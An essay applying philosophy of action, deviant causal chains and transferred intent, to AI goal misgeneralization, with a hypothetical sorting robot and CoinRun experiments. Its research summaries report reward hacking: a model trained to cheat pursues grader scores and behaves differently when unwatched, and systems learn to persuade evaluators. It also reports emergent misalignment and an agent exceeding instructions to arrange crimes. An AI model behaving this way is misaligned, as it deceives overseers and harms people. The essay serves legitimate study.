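# Are harms from misgeneralized AI goals intended by anyone? Deviant causal chains and transferred intent

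## How a trained system acquires a goal nobody wrote

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills when its surroundings change but pursues a goal its designers did not give it. The flaw stays hidden in training because the goal the designers wrote down (the specified objective) and the goal the system picked up (the learned goal) call for the same actions there. In new conditions the two goals call for different actions, and the system competently pursues the learned one. Researchers have studied this mostly as an engineering and safety problem, but it also raises the question of whether anyone intends the harm such a system causes.

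Intention matters in both moral judgment and criminal law, and two older ideas apply when an intention and its result do not line up. Philosophers of action have long argued over deviant causal chains, in which a person's intention causes the intended result, but by such an odd route that the person does not seem to have brought it about intentionally. Under the legal doctrine of transferred intent, an intention to harm one person counts toward the same kind of harm done to another. Published work that applies both ideas to misgeneralized goals is hard to find, if any exists.

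In a hypothetical case, a company trains a robot to find spoiled crates of food and crush them in a compactor. During training, the robot earns a point for each spoiled crate it compacts and nothing for anything else. Every spoiled crate in training has a red tag, and nothing else there is red. The robot learns to compact red things. When put to work, it comes across a person in a red jacket and injures them.

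### What reward does to a system

The sorting robot is trained by reinforcement learning. The designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. The system, usually a neural network, begins by acting more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely and the rest become less likely. After millions of adjustments, the network has a stable way of acting, which researchers call its policy.

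Reward filters a network's behavior from outside, preserving whatever ways of acting scored well in the situations that training happened to include. Nobody writes the reward function into the network itself. The goals "compact spoiled crates" and "compact red things" earned the robot the same score every time in training, so the score could not favor one over the other.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue that which of these goals the network ends up with depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its algorithm to pick up some patterns more readily than others. They give two conditions that must hold for a goal to misgeneralize. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the system only memorizes sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy, another goal that goes along with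 the specified objective in training and separates from it later. They point out that these conditions are weak and that almost any realistic task meets them. A system will tend to take up the proxy if it rests on simpler features than the real objective, as redness is simpler than spoilage for a camera, or if it offers success more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selected human beings for the number of their descendants and produced creatures that care about food and love.

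*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an environment as ambiguous between goals when training in it cannot distinguish between them, and proves that training there may produce goal misgeneralization. For example, if people grade a system's answers for honesty and every grade during training is correct, the system may still learn to simulate the graders instead of learning to be honest, because both policies receive the same grades. Even with error-free feedback, removing the ambiguity requires a situation in which the rival goals lead to different scores.

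### Misgeneralized goals, gamed objectives and lost skills

A robot can do the wrong thing without having a misgeneralized goal. Suppose the designers had given the robot a point for each spoiled crate that disappeared from view, and it had learned to push crates behind a shelf. It would have satisfied the written objective while defeating its purpose. This is specification gaming, and the fault lies in the written objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

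The score on the specified objective distinguishes specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. A system that games its specification scores well on the written reward, but Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it in the new conditions because it is pursuing something else. The sorting robot, for example, earned no reward for the person in the red jacket. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, instead distinguishes the two by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but correct in goal misgeneralization, though insufficient to single out one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in one system, when designers write an imperfect objective and the system then generalizes badly from it.

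The distinction between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization matters a good deal for the question of intention. When a system games its specification, somebody wrote the words it fulfilled, so one can ask what the writer meant by them. One can't ask this about a misgeneralized goal such as "compact red things," because nobody wrote it.

Plain loss of skill is a different matter again. A robot whose gripper slips on wet crates also scores badly, but it is not getting anywhere. Langosco and colleagues turned this contrast into a formula. Take τ, the record of what a system did in a new environment. One can ask how probable that record would be if it came from an agent in pursuit of some reward *R*, and how probable if it came from a device *d*, a mechanism that merely maps what it senses to what it does. Weighting every candidate reward and every candidate device by a prior probability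 η gives two totals:

$$p_{agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R) \qquad p_{dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d)$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and its behavior there is, on average, more probable under a model of goal-pursuing agents than under a model of mechanisms without goals. In a test on paths generated by preset rules through a small grid, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be. It gave 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The formula works on this toy example, but the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and it is hard to say which goals should count as candidates. For any system of realistic size, the claim that it has a particular goal remains a judgment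 based on its behavior.

Making a system more skilled does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world responds to its actions. A better model would reduce failures of skill, but if the system were wrong about which outcomes are worth pursuing, it would only pursue the wrong ones more competently. For example, a sorting robot with the wrong goal would be more dangerous to people wearing red if it were stronger and had better vision.

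### The CoinRun experiments

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles between them kill on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing them.

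Langosco and colleagues saw that this design does not distinguish between getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin, worth 10 points, against the right-hand wall. When they then moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

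A success rate alone hides this, because the route to the right often passes through the coin, so an agent that ignores the coin will still collect it much of the time. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Whether such an agent ever intended to get the coin is a separate question. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often.

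They also tested which goal the agent had learned. Their training algorithm has two parts, a "critic" that estimates future reward and an "actor" that chooses the moves and learns to favor what the critic rates highly. Across 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases it went through and kept moving right. The actor had learned to move right while the critic valued the wall, so two parts of the same trained system had learned different proxies for the coin.

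The remedy was to vary the training levels without changing the reward. Agents got far better at going for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the levels, and more variation helped further. A little variation is not always enough, though. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues originally always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the upper right corner. When they varied its position, agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

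Two of their other experiments resemble the sorting robot. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. In the other, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they could not use, so they had come to pursue keys for their own sake and not just as a means of opening chests.

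These experiments are several years old and used small agents, each trained for about 30 hours on a single graphics processor and with no memory of earlier frames. They establish that a correct reward can yield a wrong goal, but they do not show how often that happens or whether "goal" is the best word for what these agents had. In favor of the word, the agents reached the right-hand end of levels they had never seen, by routes they had to work out as they went. Against it, no state of the world would fulfill "move right", which makes it closer to a habit of going in one direction than to an aim. A later experiment adds to the doubt. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the method for deciding when to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked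 only after it had made mistakes. The likely reason was that this internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent was not rejecting the coin in favor of something else.

*Goal Misgeneralization* requires only competent behavior toward the wrong goal, not an inner desire. Langosco and colleagues likewise allow that a goal may misgeneralize in a system that has not learned to search for ways of reaching it. In this weak sense, the CoinRun agent has a learned goal. It is much less clear whether such a goal can support a claim about intention.

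### Language models

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, go through several kinds of training in succession, which makes their eventual goals harder to trace. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up this problem in simple agents that learn to seek one object and then another. It aims to predict from an agent's training history what the agent will pursue in new conditions. The evidence from language models themselves is more striking and harder to interpret.

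In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to recommend violence to users with everyday troubles and to assert that AI should enslave humanity. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalizes from the apparent intent behind the examples, not from their content alone.

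*Emergent Misalignment: Narrow Finetuning Can Produce Broadly Misaligned LLMs* (2025) describes the behavior it reports as diffuse and "non-goal-directed" and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization. Its results support that description. The model gave more misaligned answers when the questions imitated the format of its training data, for instance when it had to reply in the form of Python code, which suggests a habit or an adopted character more than an aim. Misalignment rates such as 20% also give little information about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which presents a benchmark covering eight models and thirteen training sets, warns that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

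An experiment at Anthropic gives better evidence of a learned goal. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, which is specification gaming and is expected from flawed objectives. In tests outside training, it also took long series of harmful steps in simulation to get a high score when there was a grader to satisfy, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. Behavior that switches on when a particular result is available, and that finds different means to it in different settings, is much of what people mean by a goal. The model's written reasoning also expressed a strong desire for the score, though such text is weaker evidence than its behavior. Because the researchers created these conditions on purpose, the result shows what heavy exposure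 to cheating can do, not what ordinary training does.

A model's behavior in training cannot settle which goal it has acquired, since it can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses CoinRun as an example of this, and proposes testing whether a model is seeking reward by giving it contrasting beliefs.

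### Intending, foreseeing and causing

Whether or not a system has goals in any rich sense, the people around it do, and the harm may relate to what they wanted in different ways. A dentist who drills a tooth intends to remove the decay, and she intends the drilling as her means. She foresees that it will hurt, but her plan would succeed just as well if the patient felt nothing. If the patient turns out to be allergic to her gloves, she also causes a rash that she neither wanted nor expected. A result is intended when it is the agent's end or a means to that end. Any other result is a side effect, whether or not the agent foresaw it. One useful test is whether the agent's plan would have failed if the result had not occurred.

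None of the robot designers' plans would have failed if the person in the red jacket had walked away unhurt. The designers caused the injury in the sense that it would not have happened without them, but so did the deployer who put the robot to work and whoever chose red for the tags. Since so many people can cause a harm in this sense, the fact that someone caused it does little to show that they intended it.

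Foresight is harder to assign, because it comes in degrees and at different levels of detail. A designer who knows the CoinRun experiments can foresee that a robot may learn to pursue some proxy without knowing that this robot has learned to pursue red. The deployer may know that the night shift wears red jackets but not that the robot goes by color, so each has only part of the knowledge needed to foresee the accident.

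The robot fits the dentist's pattern badly. Her patient's pain is distinct from the removal of decay, but the red thing the robot started compacting was the person. The event matches the robot's learned goal when described as compacting something red, but nothing the robot learned corresponds to the same event described as injuring a human being.

There are four possible answers to the question of who intended the injury. The first is that nobody did, because no person wanted it as an end or a means and a robot has no real intentions. The second is that the system did, because it picked out its target and steered toward what it did to that target. The third is that a person did, because their intention transfers from the object they had in mind to the one the machine struck. The fourth is that intention is the wrong test, and the people involved should answer for what they knew, risked or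 neglected.

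## Deviant causal chains in the theory of action

Philosophers of action discuss deviant causal chains mainly as an objection to the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson put forward in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

Davidson wanted to explain what it is to do something for a reason. Suppose a man has two reasons to open a window, because the room is stuffy and the draft will annoy his roommate. Either reason would make sense of his opening it, but he may do it for the air alone. Davidson held that the man acts on the reason that causes him to open it. On this view, a reason consists of a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind, such as a desire, a principle, a taste or a moral view, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Together they rationalize the action, meaning that they show what the agent saw in favor of it. In its simplest form, the theory is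 that a person does something intentionally if attitudes that rationalize the action also cause it.

The theory applies to actions under particular descriptions. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci gives the example of someone who flips a switch to light a room. She flips it intentionally, because she believes that doing so will light the room. If the light also wakes a dog, she has woken the dog by the same movement, but not intentionally, since nothing she wanted or believed gave her a reason to wake it.

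Davidson hoped to explain intentional action using only wants, beliefs, bodily movements and causes. A later version of the theory falls short of this standard if it adds that the agent must act "intentionally" or "be in control" without explaining those words, because it then relies on the idea that the theory was supposed to explain.

### The climber, the driver and the gunman

Davidson found the difficulty himself in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens, and the other man falls. His attitudes rationalize letting go and cause him to let go, but he never chose to do it.

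Roderick Chisholm had published a similar case in 1966. A man plans to kill his uncle for an inheritance, and the thought so agitates him that he drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. In a third case, from Daniel Bennett, an unpracticed gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

All three cases satisfy the bare theory, but hardly anyone would agree that any of the men killed his victim intentionally. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, imagines the agent protesting afterwards, "I didn't mean to do it like that." If the protest is sincere, a theory of action should explain why it is correct. The bare theory cannot, because it places no condition on the causal route to the death.

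The cases go wrong at different points. The climber's goes wrong between his state of mind and his first movement. This is called basic deviance because it affects basic actions, the things a person does without having to do something else first, such as opening his hand. When the rope slips, the climber performs no action. *Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul 2011) describes a general way to construct such cases, in which an intention causes an involuntary bodily response that fulfills the intention by accident. In Alfred Mele's example, a philosopher intends to knock over his glass to distract his commentator, and the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass to the floor.

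The gunman, by contrast, intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at his enemy. Events departed from his plan only afterwards, which makes this a case of nonbasic deviance. In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein describes a version in which the missed shot wakes a second assassin, who kills the enemy, and notes that the law leaves open how closely the actual causal chain must match the planned one.

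Both kinds of deviance can occur inside the agent's body. Ralf Stoecker imagines a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a useless substance. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which settles his stomach. Everything happens inside him, but the chain goes wrong after he has acted, so his case belongs with the gunman's.

Sometimes the agent is wrong about a fact, but no causal process goes astray. Suppose a man on his way to kill his uncle shoots someone he takes for a watchman blocking the door, and it is his uncle. The bullet killed the man he aimed at, in the way he meant it to, and he was mistaken only about who that man was. Mele calls this tertiary waywardness, and Christoph Lumer has pointed out that "deviant causal chain" is strictly the wrong name for it. Chisholm's driver comes close to it. Keil counts him as clearly acting intentionally,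 since he was driving the car, and it killed the pedestrian in the way cars ordinarily do. The driver did not mistake his uncle for someone else, but he did not know whom he was about to hit, and unlike the shooter, he did not mean to hit anyone at that moment.

### Matching the agent's plan

Most defenders of the causal theory respond by requiring that the attitudes cause the deed in the right way, and then try to say what the right way is. In an early attempt, Jerome Shaffer proposed in 1968 that when an end requires a means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if he also brings about the means intentionally. This rule excludes the driver, because the uncle's death required running him over and the driver did not do that intentionally. It also excludes the gunman, who did not intentionally startle the pigs. Later writers put the same idea in terms of plans. An intention often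 includes a series of steps as well as an outcome, and the outcome must come about through those steps.

This rule does not cover the climber. A person does not open his hand by doing something else, so there is no earlier step to compare with a plan. Replacing Davidson's wants and beliefs with a fully formed intention does not help, because the climber might form the intention to let go and lose control of his hands a moment later.

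The rule has a different problem with clear successes. Carl Ginet describes a soccer player who kicks the ball at the goal and scores even though the goalkeeper deflects it slightly. The player scored intentionally, although the ball did not travel as he expected. Keil argues that this is the normal situation, since almost nothing happens exactly as planned. If every departure from the plan made an action unintentional, nobody would do anything intentionally. If only large departures do, the rule must specify which departures are large. Measuring distance would not be enough, because a marksman who allowed for the wind may kill intentionally even if the bullet swerves by a meter.

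### A normal mechanism

Alvin Goldman argued in 1970 that wants and beliefs lead to action in a characteristic way, but that it is unfair to demand a full account of that way from a philosophical analysis, because it would take extensive knowledge of the nervous system. David Armstrong compared the agent to a computer. A result counts as a computer's output only if it comes from the machine's standard operation, not from a disorder inside it. In the same way, a deed would be intentional only if the mechanisms that normally turn attitudes into movements were working properly.

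This fits the climber fairly well, because something other than his usual muscle control opened his hand. Mele tries to specify what it disrupts by imagining creatures whose motor control shuts down whenever anything interferes with the normal guidance of a movement. An unnerved climber of this sort could not perform the action of dropping his partner, though his hands might still slip. Mele leaves open whether humans are built like that.

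The gunman is a much harder case for this approach. He deliberated, his brain sent the right signals, and he pulled the trigger just as he meant to. A complete account of his nervous system would show no fault, because the trouble lies with his aim and the pigs. The man who shot the supposed watchman had a healthy nervous system too. Many philosophers, including Davidson, have thought basic deviance is the harder kind. Keil thinks the gunman's kind is harder, because physiology might someday explain what happened to the climber but could never explain what was wrong with the gunman's killing.

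Keil also doubts that scientists could find the right mechanism by themselves. He compares deviant chains to a drug's side effects, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them. No chemical test could separate the two, and someone would likewise have to tell physiologists which movements were unintentional before they could look for a common cause. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Doctors identified many diseases by patients' complaints long before anyone found the mechanisms behind them.

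Myles Brand proposed a stricter rule, that there can be no causal gap between the mental event and the start of the bodily process. This rules out cases where an attack of nerves comes between them. But the rule excludes too much, because people often act intentionally even when time and other events separate the thought from the movement. John Bishop also questioned whether a cause can be immediately next to its effect, any more than two points on a line can be immediately next to each other.

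### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

Christopher Peacocke in 1979 and Bishop in 1989 examined how behavior depends on the content of an intention. In Bishop's version, a person exercises control if, over a wide enough range of cases, a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behavior. If the climber had intended to pay out the rope slowly, or to let go with only his left hand, his nerves would still have made him drop it in the same way. A climber who lets go on purpose would have moved his hands differently had his intention been different.

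Bishop's formula concerns the link between an intention and a bodily movement, but one can extend it to later effects. If the gunman had meant to shoot someone else in the same field, the noise would still have made the pigs trample the same victim. His killing therefore also fails the extended test, because who died did not depend on whom he meant to kill.

The test has to allow for people with limited abilities. Scott Sehon's example is a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds, although he would have moved it at the same speed if he had aimed at 69 or 71. He moved it intentionally, so the test can't require intentions and movements to correspond one to one. Bishop can say that they need only correspond within rough ranges. Erasmus Mayr answers with a man who can wiggle his ears but can't vary how he does it. A second man lacks this ability, but he intends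 to wiggle his ears, and the intention makes them wiggle by some deviant route. Neither man's ears would have moved without the intention, and intending a slightly different wiggle would not have changed how they moved. The test therefore has to treat the two men alike, though only the first wiggled his ears intentionally.

A defender can reply that the man with the ability could do it again tomorrow and the other man probably could not. That seems right, but it explains the difference by how reliably each man succeeds when his intention stays the same, whereas the sensitivity test compared different intentions.

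### Guidance and control

Harry Frankfurt rejected the idea that how a movement was caused makes it an action. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he argued that it depends on whether the person is guiding the movement while it happens. Guidance does not require constant effort. In his example, a driver lets his car coast downhill, satisfied with its speed and direction. He may never touch the brake or the wheel, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber is unable to intervene in what his hands do. In Frankfurt's own deviant case, a man at a party intends to spill his drink as a signal to his fellow criminals and becomes so anxious that his hand trembles and spills it.

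Building on this proposal, Di Nucci argues that deviant cases convince people only because someone in them lacks control. The climber loses control of his hands, and the gunman faces events that no one could control, such as a stampede. If control is necessary for action, then causes alone cannot make something an action, and the causal theory is false even if someone finds a way around the examples. Di Nucci acknowledges that this argument is too quick. The examples show that people look for control when they judge whether a deed was intentional, but a causal theorist may still be able to explain control in causal terms.

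Frankfurt's idea also has trouble with an ordinary successful shot, because the marksman can't guide the bullet once it has left the gun. Keil makes this objection to John Searle, who required that an agent's intention remain effective through every stage of an action. If guidance has to last until the bullet hits the victim, nobody has ever shot anyone intentionally. If it only has to last until the finger has pulled the trigger, the gunman with the wild pigs also had enough guidance.

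To avoid this, one can assess the causal route before the agent acts. Mele and Paul Moser gave a long definition of this kind in 1994. The agent must follow a plan that guides her, and the plan must be a reliable means to the result in her circumstances. Also, either events must unfold much as her evidence suggested they would, or her success must come from a reliable skill. The gunman in the wild pigs case meets none of these conditions. Di Nucci maintains that deviant cases still defeat the definition. Some of its key words ("suitably", "significantly") also leave a good deal to judgment.

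Other philosophers of control define it by success across a range of circumstances. They keep the agent's plan fixed and consider how his actual situation, including his nerves, skill and surroundings, might have varied. A success is not deviant if it is normal for this agent in such circumstances and if the route he took usually leads to it. A badly aimed shot near a herd of pigs hardly ever kills its target. This version also gives the right answer about the soccer player, since a hard shot with a slight deflection often goes in, and it doesn't use control to explain control.

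The account's results depend on which circumstances one includes, and choosing them takes judgment. Very easy successes are also a problem. If the climber's grip is so poor that the rope will slip if he breathes deeply, shivers or looks down, then whatever he does after forming his intention will drop his partner, so his success is reliable even if panic loosens his fingers. Defenders reply that if he planned to let go in a particular way, he did not carry out his plan. If he planned only to cause the fall somehow, they accept that his success was not deviant. Many people would hesitate to call a panicky slip intentional, however easy it was. A player who makes a difficult shot only 4% of the time may hit and miss in exactly the same way, and defenders treat his hits as lucky but not deviant. The account does not cover cases of mistaken identity.

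| Test | Rule | Cases it gets right | Cases that trouble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The result comes about through the steps the agent intended | The driver and the gunman | The climber; the soccer player's deflected shot |
| Mechanism | The attitudes work through the normal machinery of action | The climber, if physiology can identify the fault | The gunman, whose body worked normally |
| Sensitivity | A different intention would have led to different behavior | The climber | The two men whose ears wiggle |
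| Control | The agent guides the deed, or would usually succeed by this route | The climber; the gunman, if control means reliable success | The bullet in flight; the climber with the very poor grip |

McDonnell makes a different kind of attempt in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, arguing that three well-known examples of deviant chains all break a rule Stephen Yablo proposed for causation in general, that a cause should be proportional to its effect. Roughly, the cause should include enough to produce the effect and nothing unnecessary.

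### Whether anyone can specify the right way

Davidson did not think anyone could complete the theory in this way, and he wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action. He argued that a list of conditions that excluded every wrong causal route would amount to a law, because an intentional action of the specified type would follow whenever the conditions held. Such a law would not have to mention causes. He thought people speak of causes when they lack detailed and accurate laws, and he called the mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance".

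Davidson had independent reasons for thinking that no such law exists. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, he denied that any strict laws connect mental states with physical states or with other mental states. We find out what a person believes and wants by interpreting their beliefs and desires together, on the assumption that the person is broadly rational, and a standard of rationality has no place in physical laws.

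This argument applies only to conditions that are meant to hold without exception, and the more careful tests do not claim that. They require that success be reliable enough or that the departure from the plan not be too great, so they could be true and useful without being strict laws. They would leave borderline cases, but so does the ordinary idea of doing something intentionally. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) instead argues that no general criterion is needed.

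Keil agrees with Davidson's conclusion and supports it by arguing that a plan is much less detailed than the events that follow it. He compares a plan to a novel. Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she has one, whereas every real person either has one or does not. The gunman's plan leaves out the pigs in the same way. He didn't know they were there, so he planned neither to startle them nor to avoid startling them, and at most he assumed that things would go smoothly. Keil therefore holds that the stampede fills a gap in the plan rather than conflicting with any particular part of it.

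The gunman can fill the gap only afterwards, when he says that he did not mean to kill his enemy like that. Keil answers that a causal chain is deviant when it departs from the course of events that would have fitted the agent's intention as he specifies it in retrospect. This does not help the causal theory, because what the agent says afterwards cannot have been among the causes of what he did.

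Keil considers three objections. The first is that there was no deviance if nobody ever discovers that a fatal bullet bounced off a rock. He replies that there was, and that his claim is only about when deviance can be detected. The second is a variant in which the gunman thought of the pigs beforehand and dismissed the risk, while intending to kill with a well-aimed shot to the head. Keil says the gunman's intention failed, because he did not get what he intended. The third and hardest is that nothing in the agent's earlier state of mind ruled out the pigs, so it is unclear why anyone should believe his later account. Keil answers that the agent's state of mind did settle what he would have said if someone who knew the future had asked him about the pigs in advance, and that an honest account afterwards must agree with that.

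To decide whether a deviation is great enough to make a result unintentional, Keil borrows a test from Lumer and asks whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication. The soccer player would have, so he scored intentionally. The test works less well for a gunman who does not care how his enemy dies. He might have fired just as readily if he had known that a missed shot would make the pigs trample his enemy, yet it is hard to believe that he intentionally killed someone by a stampede he knew nothing about. Keil says that if the gunman had known about the pigs, he would have included them in his plan and there would have been no deviance. That is true, but he did not know about them. Keil also denies, in the same chapter, that anyone can have an intention that accepts every possible route in advance, which fits poorly with a test that treats an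 indifferent killer's willingness as enough for intentional killing.

### Deviance without a causal theory

Another way to avoid the problem is to give up the idea that a special kind of cause turns a movement into an intentional action. Many philosophers who do this follow Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and emphasize that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves. On one version of the view, this practical knowledge makes a series of movements into an action of a certain kind. Paul compares it to a formal cause in Aristotle's sense, which is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The causal theory relies instead on efficient causes, which make things happen. Mele's philosopher did not know he was distracting anyone by means of his shaking hand, so on Anscombe's approach he performed no such action.

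Paul argues that this approach has its own deviance problem, which she illustrates with two gardeners adapted from Anscombe. Each pumps water into the cistern of a house, knowing that the water is poisoned and that the people in the house, a gang of evil politicians, will drink it. One gardener wants the politicians dead so that another party can take power, while the other only wants his pay. They move their arms in the same way and know the same things about what they are doing. If knowledge of this kind determines what a person does intentionally, both gardeners poison the politicians intentionally, even though the poisoning is a side effect for the one who only wants his pay. Paul calls this deviant formal causation.

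The gardeners are hard to separate by their reasons, because the indifferent gardener also made his decision knowing about the poison. If asked why he was poisoning the household, he could truthfully say that he had to fill the cistern to earn his pay and there was no other water. One could accept, as Henry Sidgwick did, that people intend everything they foresee, but then one loses the distinction between intending a harm and only foreseeing it, which people rely on when they praise and blame.

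Appealing to the agent's desires does not correctly separate intended harms from side effects either. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a bomber who wants to terrify the enemy by killing civilians needs them only to seem dead until the war is over, so on this approach their actual deaths would be a side effect. And the indifferent gardener might be a reluctant sadist who would enjoy the deaths but do nothing extra to bring them about.

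Paul's own solution is to treat an intention as a commitment to bringing something about, distinct from both belief and desire. One can find out what someone is committed to by asking what he would do if the result were in danger. If the household switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, and the indifferent one would go on pumping. This test resembles asking whether the dentist's plan would have failed if her patient had felt nothing. Paul argues that a causal theory can explain the difference between the gardeners, because each one's commitment causes him to be ready to adjust his behavior in some ways and not others. Causal theorists who regard intention as a kind of belief face the same difficulty as Anscombe's followers.

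Paul's argument does not solve the climber case for the causal theory, since the climber's commitment could unnerve him as easily as his wants and beliefs did. She thinks some proposed solutions are promising but that none is generally accepted, and she allows that Anscombe's followers may yet find an answer to the gardeners case. *Reasons and Action Explanation* likewise argues that the question of how an agent's reasons guide her threatens every theory of action. Paul also grants that there may be no fact about whether a person is committed to a foreseen effect that happens to suit him, since he may never have decided whether he would try to secure it.

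## The view that nobody intended the harm

Neither the sorting robot's designers, nor the deployer who wanted a clear floor, nor whoever chose red for the tags sought to injure the person in the red jacket, either as an end or as a means, so no human intended the injury.

Goal misgeneralization supports this argument better than most accidents do, because the designers have recorded what they wanted. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned points for visiting colored spheres in the correct order and lost points for visiting a wrong one. During training it shared the environment with an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and lost more and more points, although it could observe its own rewards. The designers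 had specified in advance, by giving wrong visits a negative reward, that they did not want this behavior, whereas a dentist whose gloves give a patient a rash has probably never thought about rashes.

The word "nobody" also covers the robot, and whether a trained system can have intentions is a separate dispute. Even if it cannot, the people who physically carried out the harm may not have intended it either. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes how this can happen with an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal with little supervision and can hire people through online labor platforms. Suppose a user gives the agent a lawful aim, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and arranges a crime as a series of small jobs. The user did not ask for a crime, and the people who do the jobs may not know they are taking part in one.

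### Why the accident is not a deviant chain

Like the gunman with the wild pigs, the designers started a causal chain that took a course they did not foresee. But the gunman got the result he intended, and the designers did not. Keil distinguishes three things that can happen when something unforeseen interferes with a plan: the agent may not get the result he wanted, he may work the surprise into his plan and get the result anyway, or he may get the result in a way he neither planned nor foresaw. Only in the third case is the chain deviant, so a deviant chain requires an outcome that fulfills an intention the agent already had.

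By this standard the accident was a plain failure, because the designers intended the robot to compact spoiled crates and it injured a person. Unlike the gunman, who can protest only that he did not mean to kill his enemy that way, the designers would say that they did not mean to hurt anyone.

The designers never wanted the injury, so their case is easier to judge than the gunman's. He got what he wanted, so philosophers need an account of the right causal route to explain why he did not bring it about intentionally. The designers' case needs no such account, so the unsolved problems with the plan, sensitivity and control tests do not weaken the claim that no person intended the injury.

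Redescribing the designers' intention does not make it match what happened. They intended the robot to compact its targets, and the person in red was one of its targets, but an intention covers its objects only as the person who has it thinks of them. The designers thought of the targets as spoiled crates. Someone who knows what the robot learned can substitute "red things", but the designers could not have done so before they found out. Keil makes a similar point about all intentions formed in advance, which are directed at an action of some type, under some description, and cannot single out a particular future event.

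Suppose tests reveal that the robot finds crates by color, and the designers keep it anyway and tell the deployer to go on using red tags. Its use of color is then part of their plan, so they intend it. They still do not intend to injure anyone, but they can no longer call a resulting injury unforeseeable.

### Success in training as a deviant chain

Earlier, in training, the result does match the designers' intention. The designers of a CoinRun agent want it to collect the coin, and it does, because it heads right and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. They get the result they intended, but in a way they did not plan. Philosophers devised tests for deviance with human bodies and bullets in mind, but one can also apply the tests to people who act through a training run.

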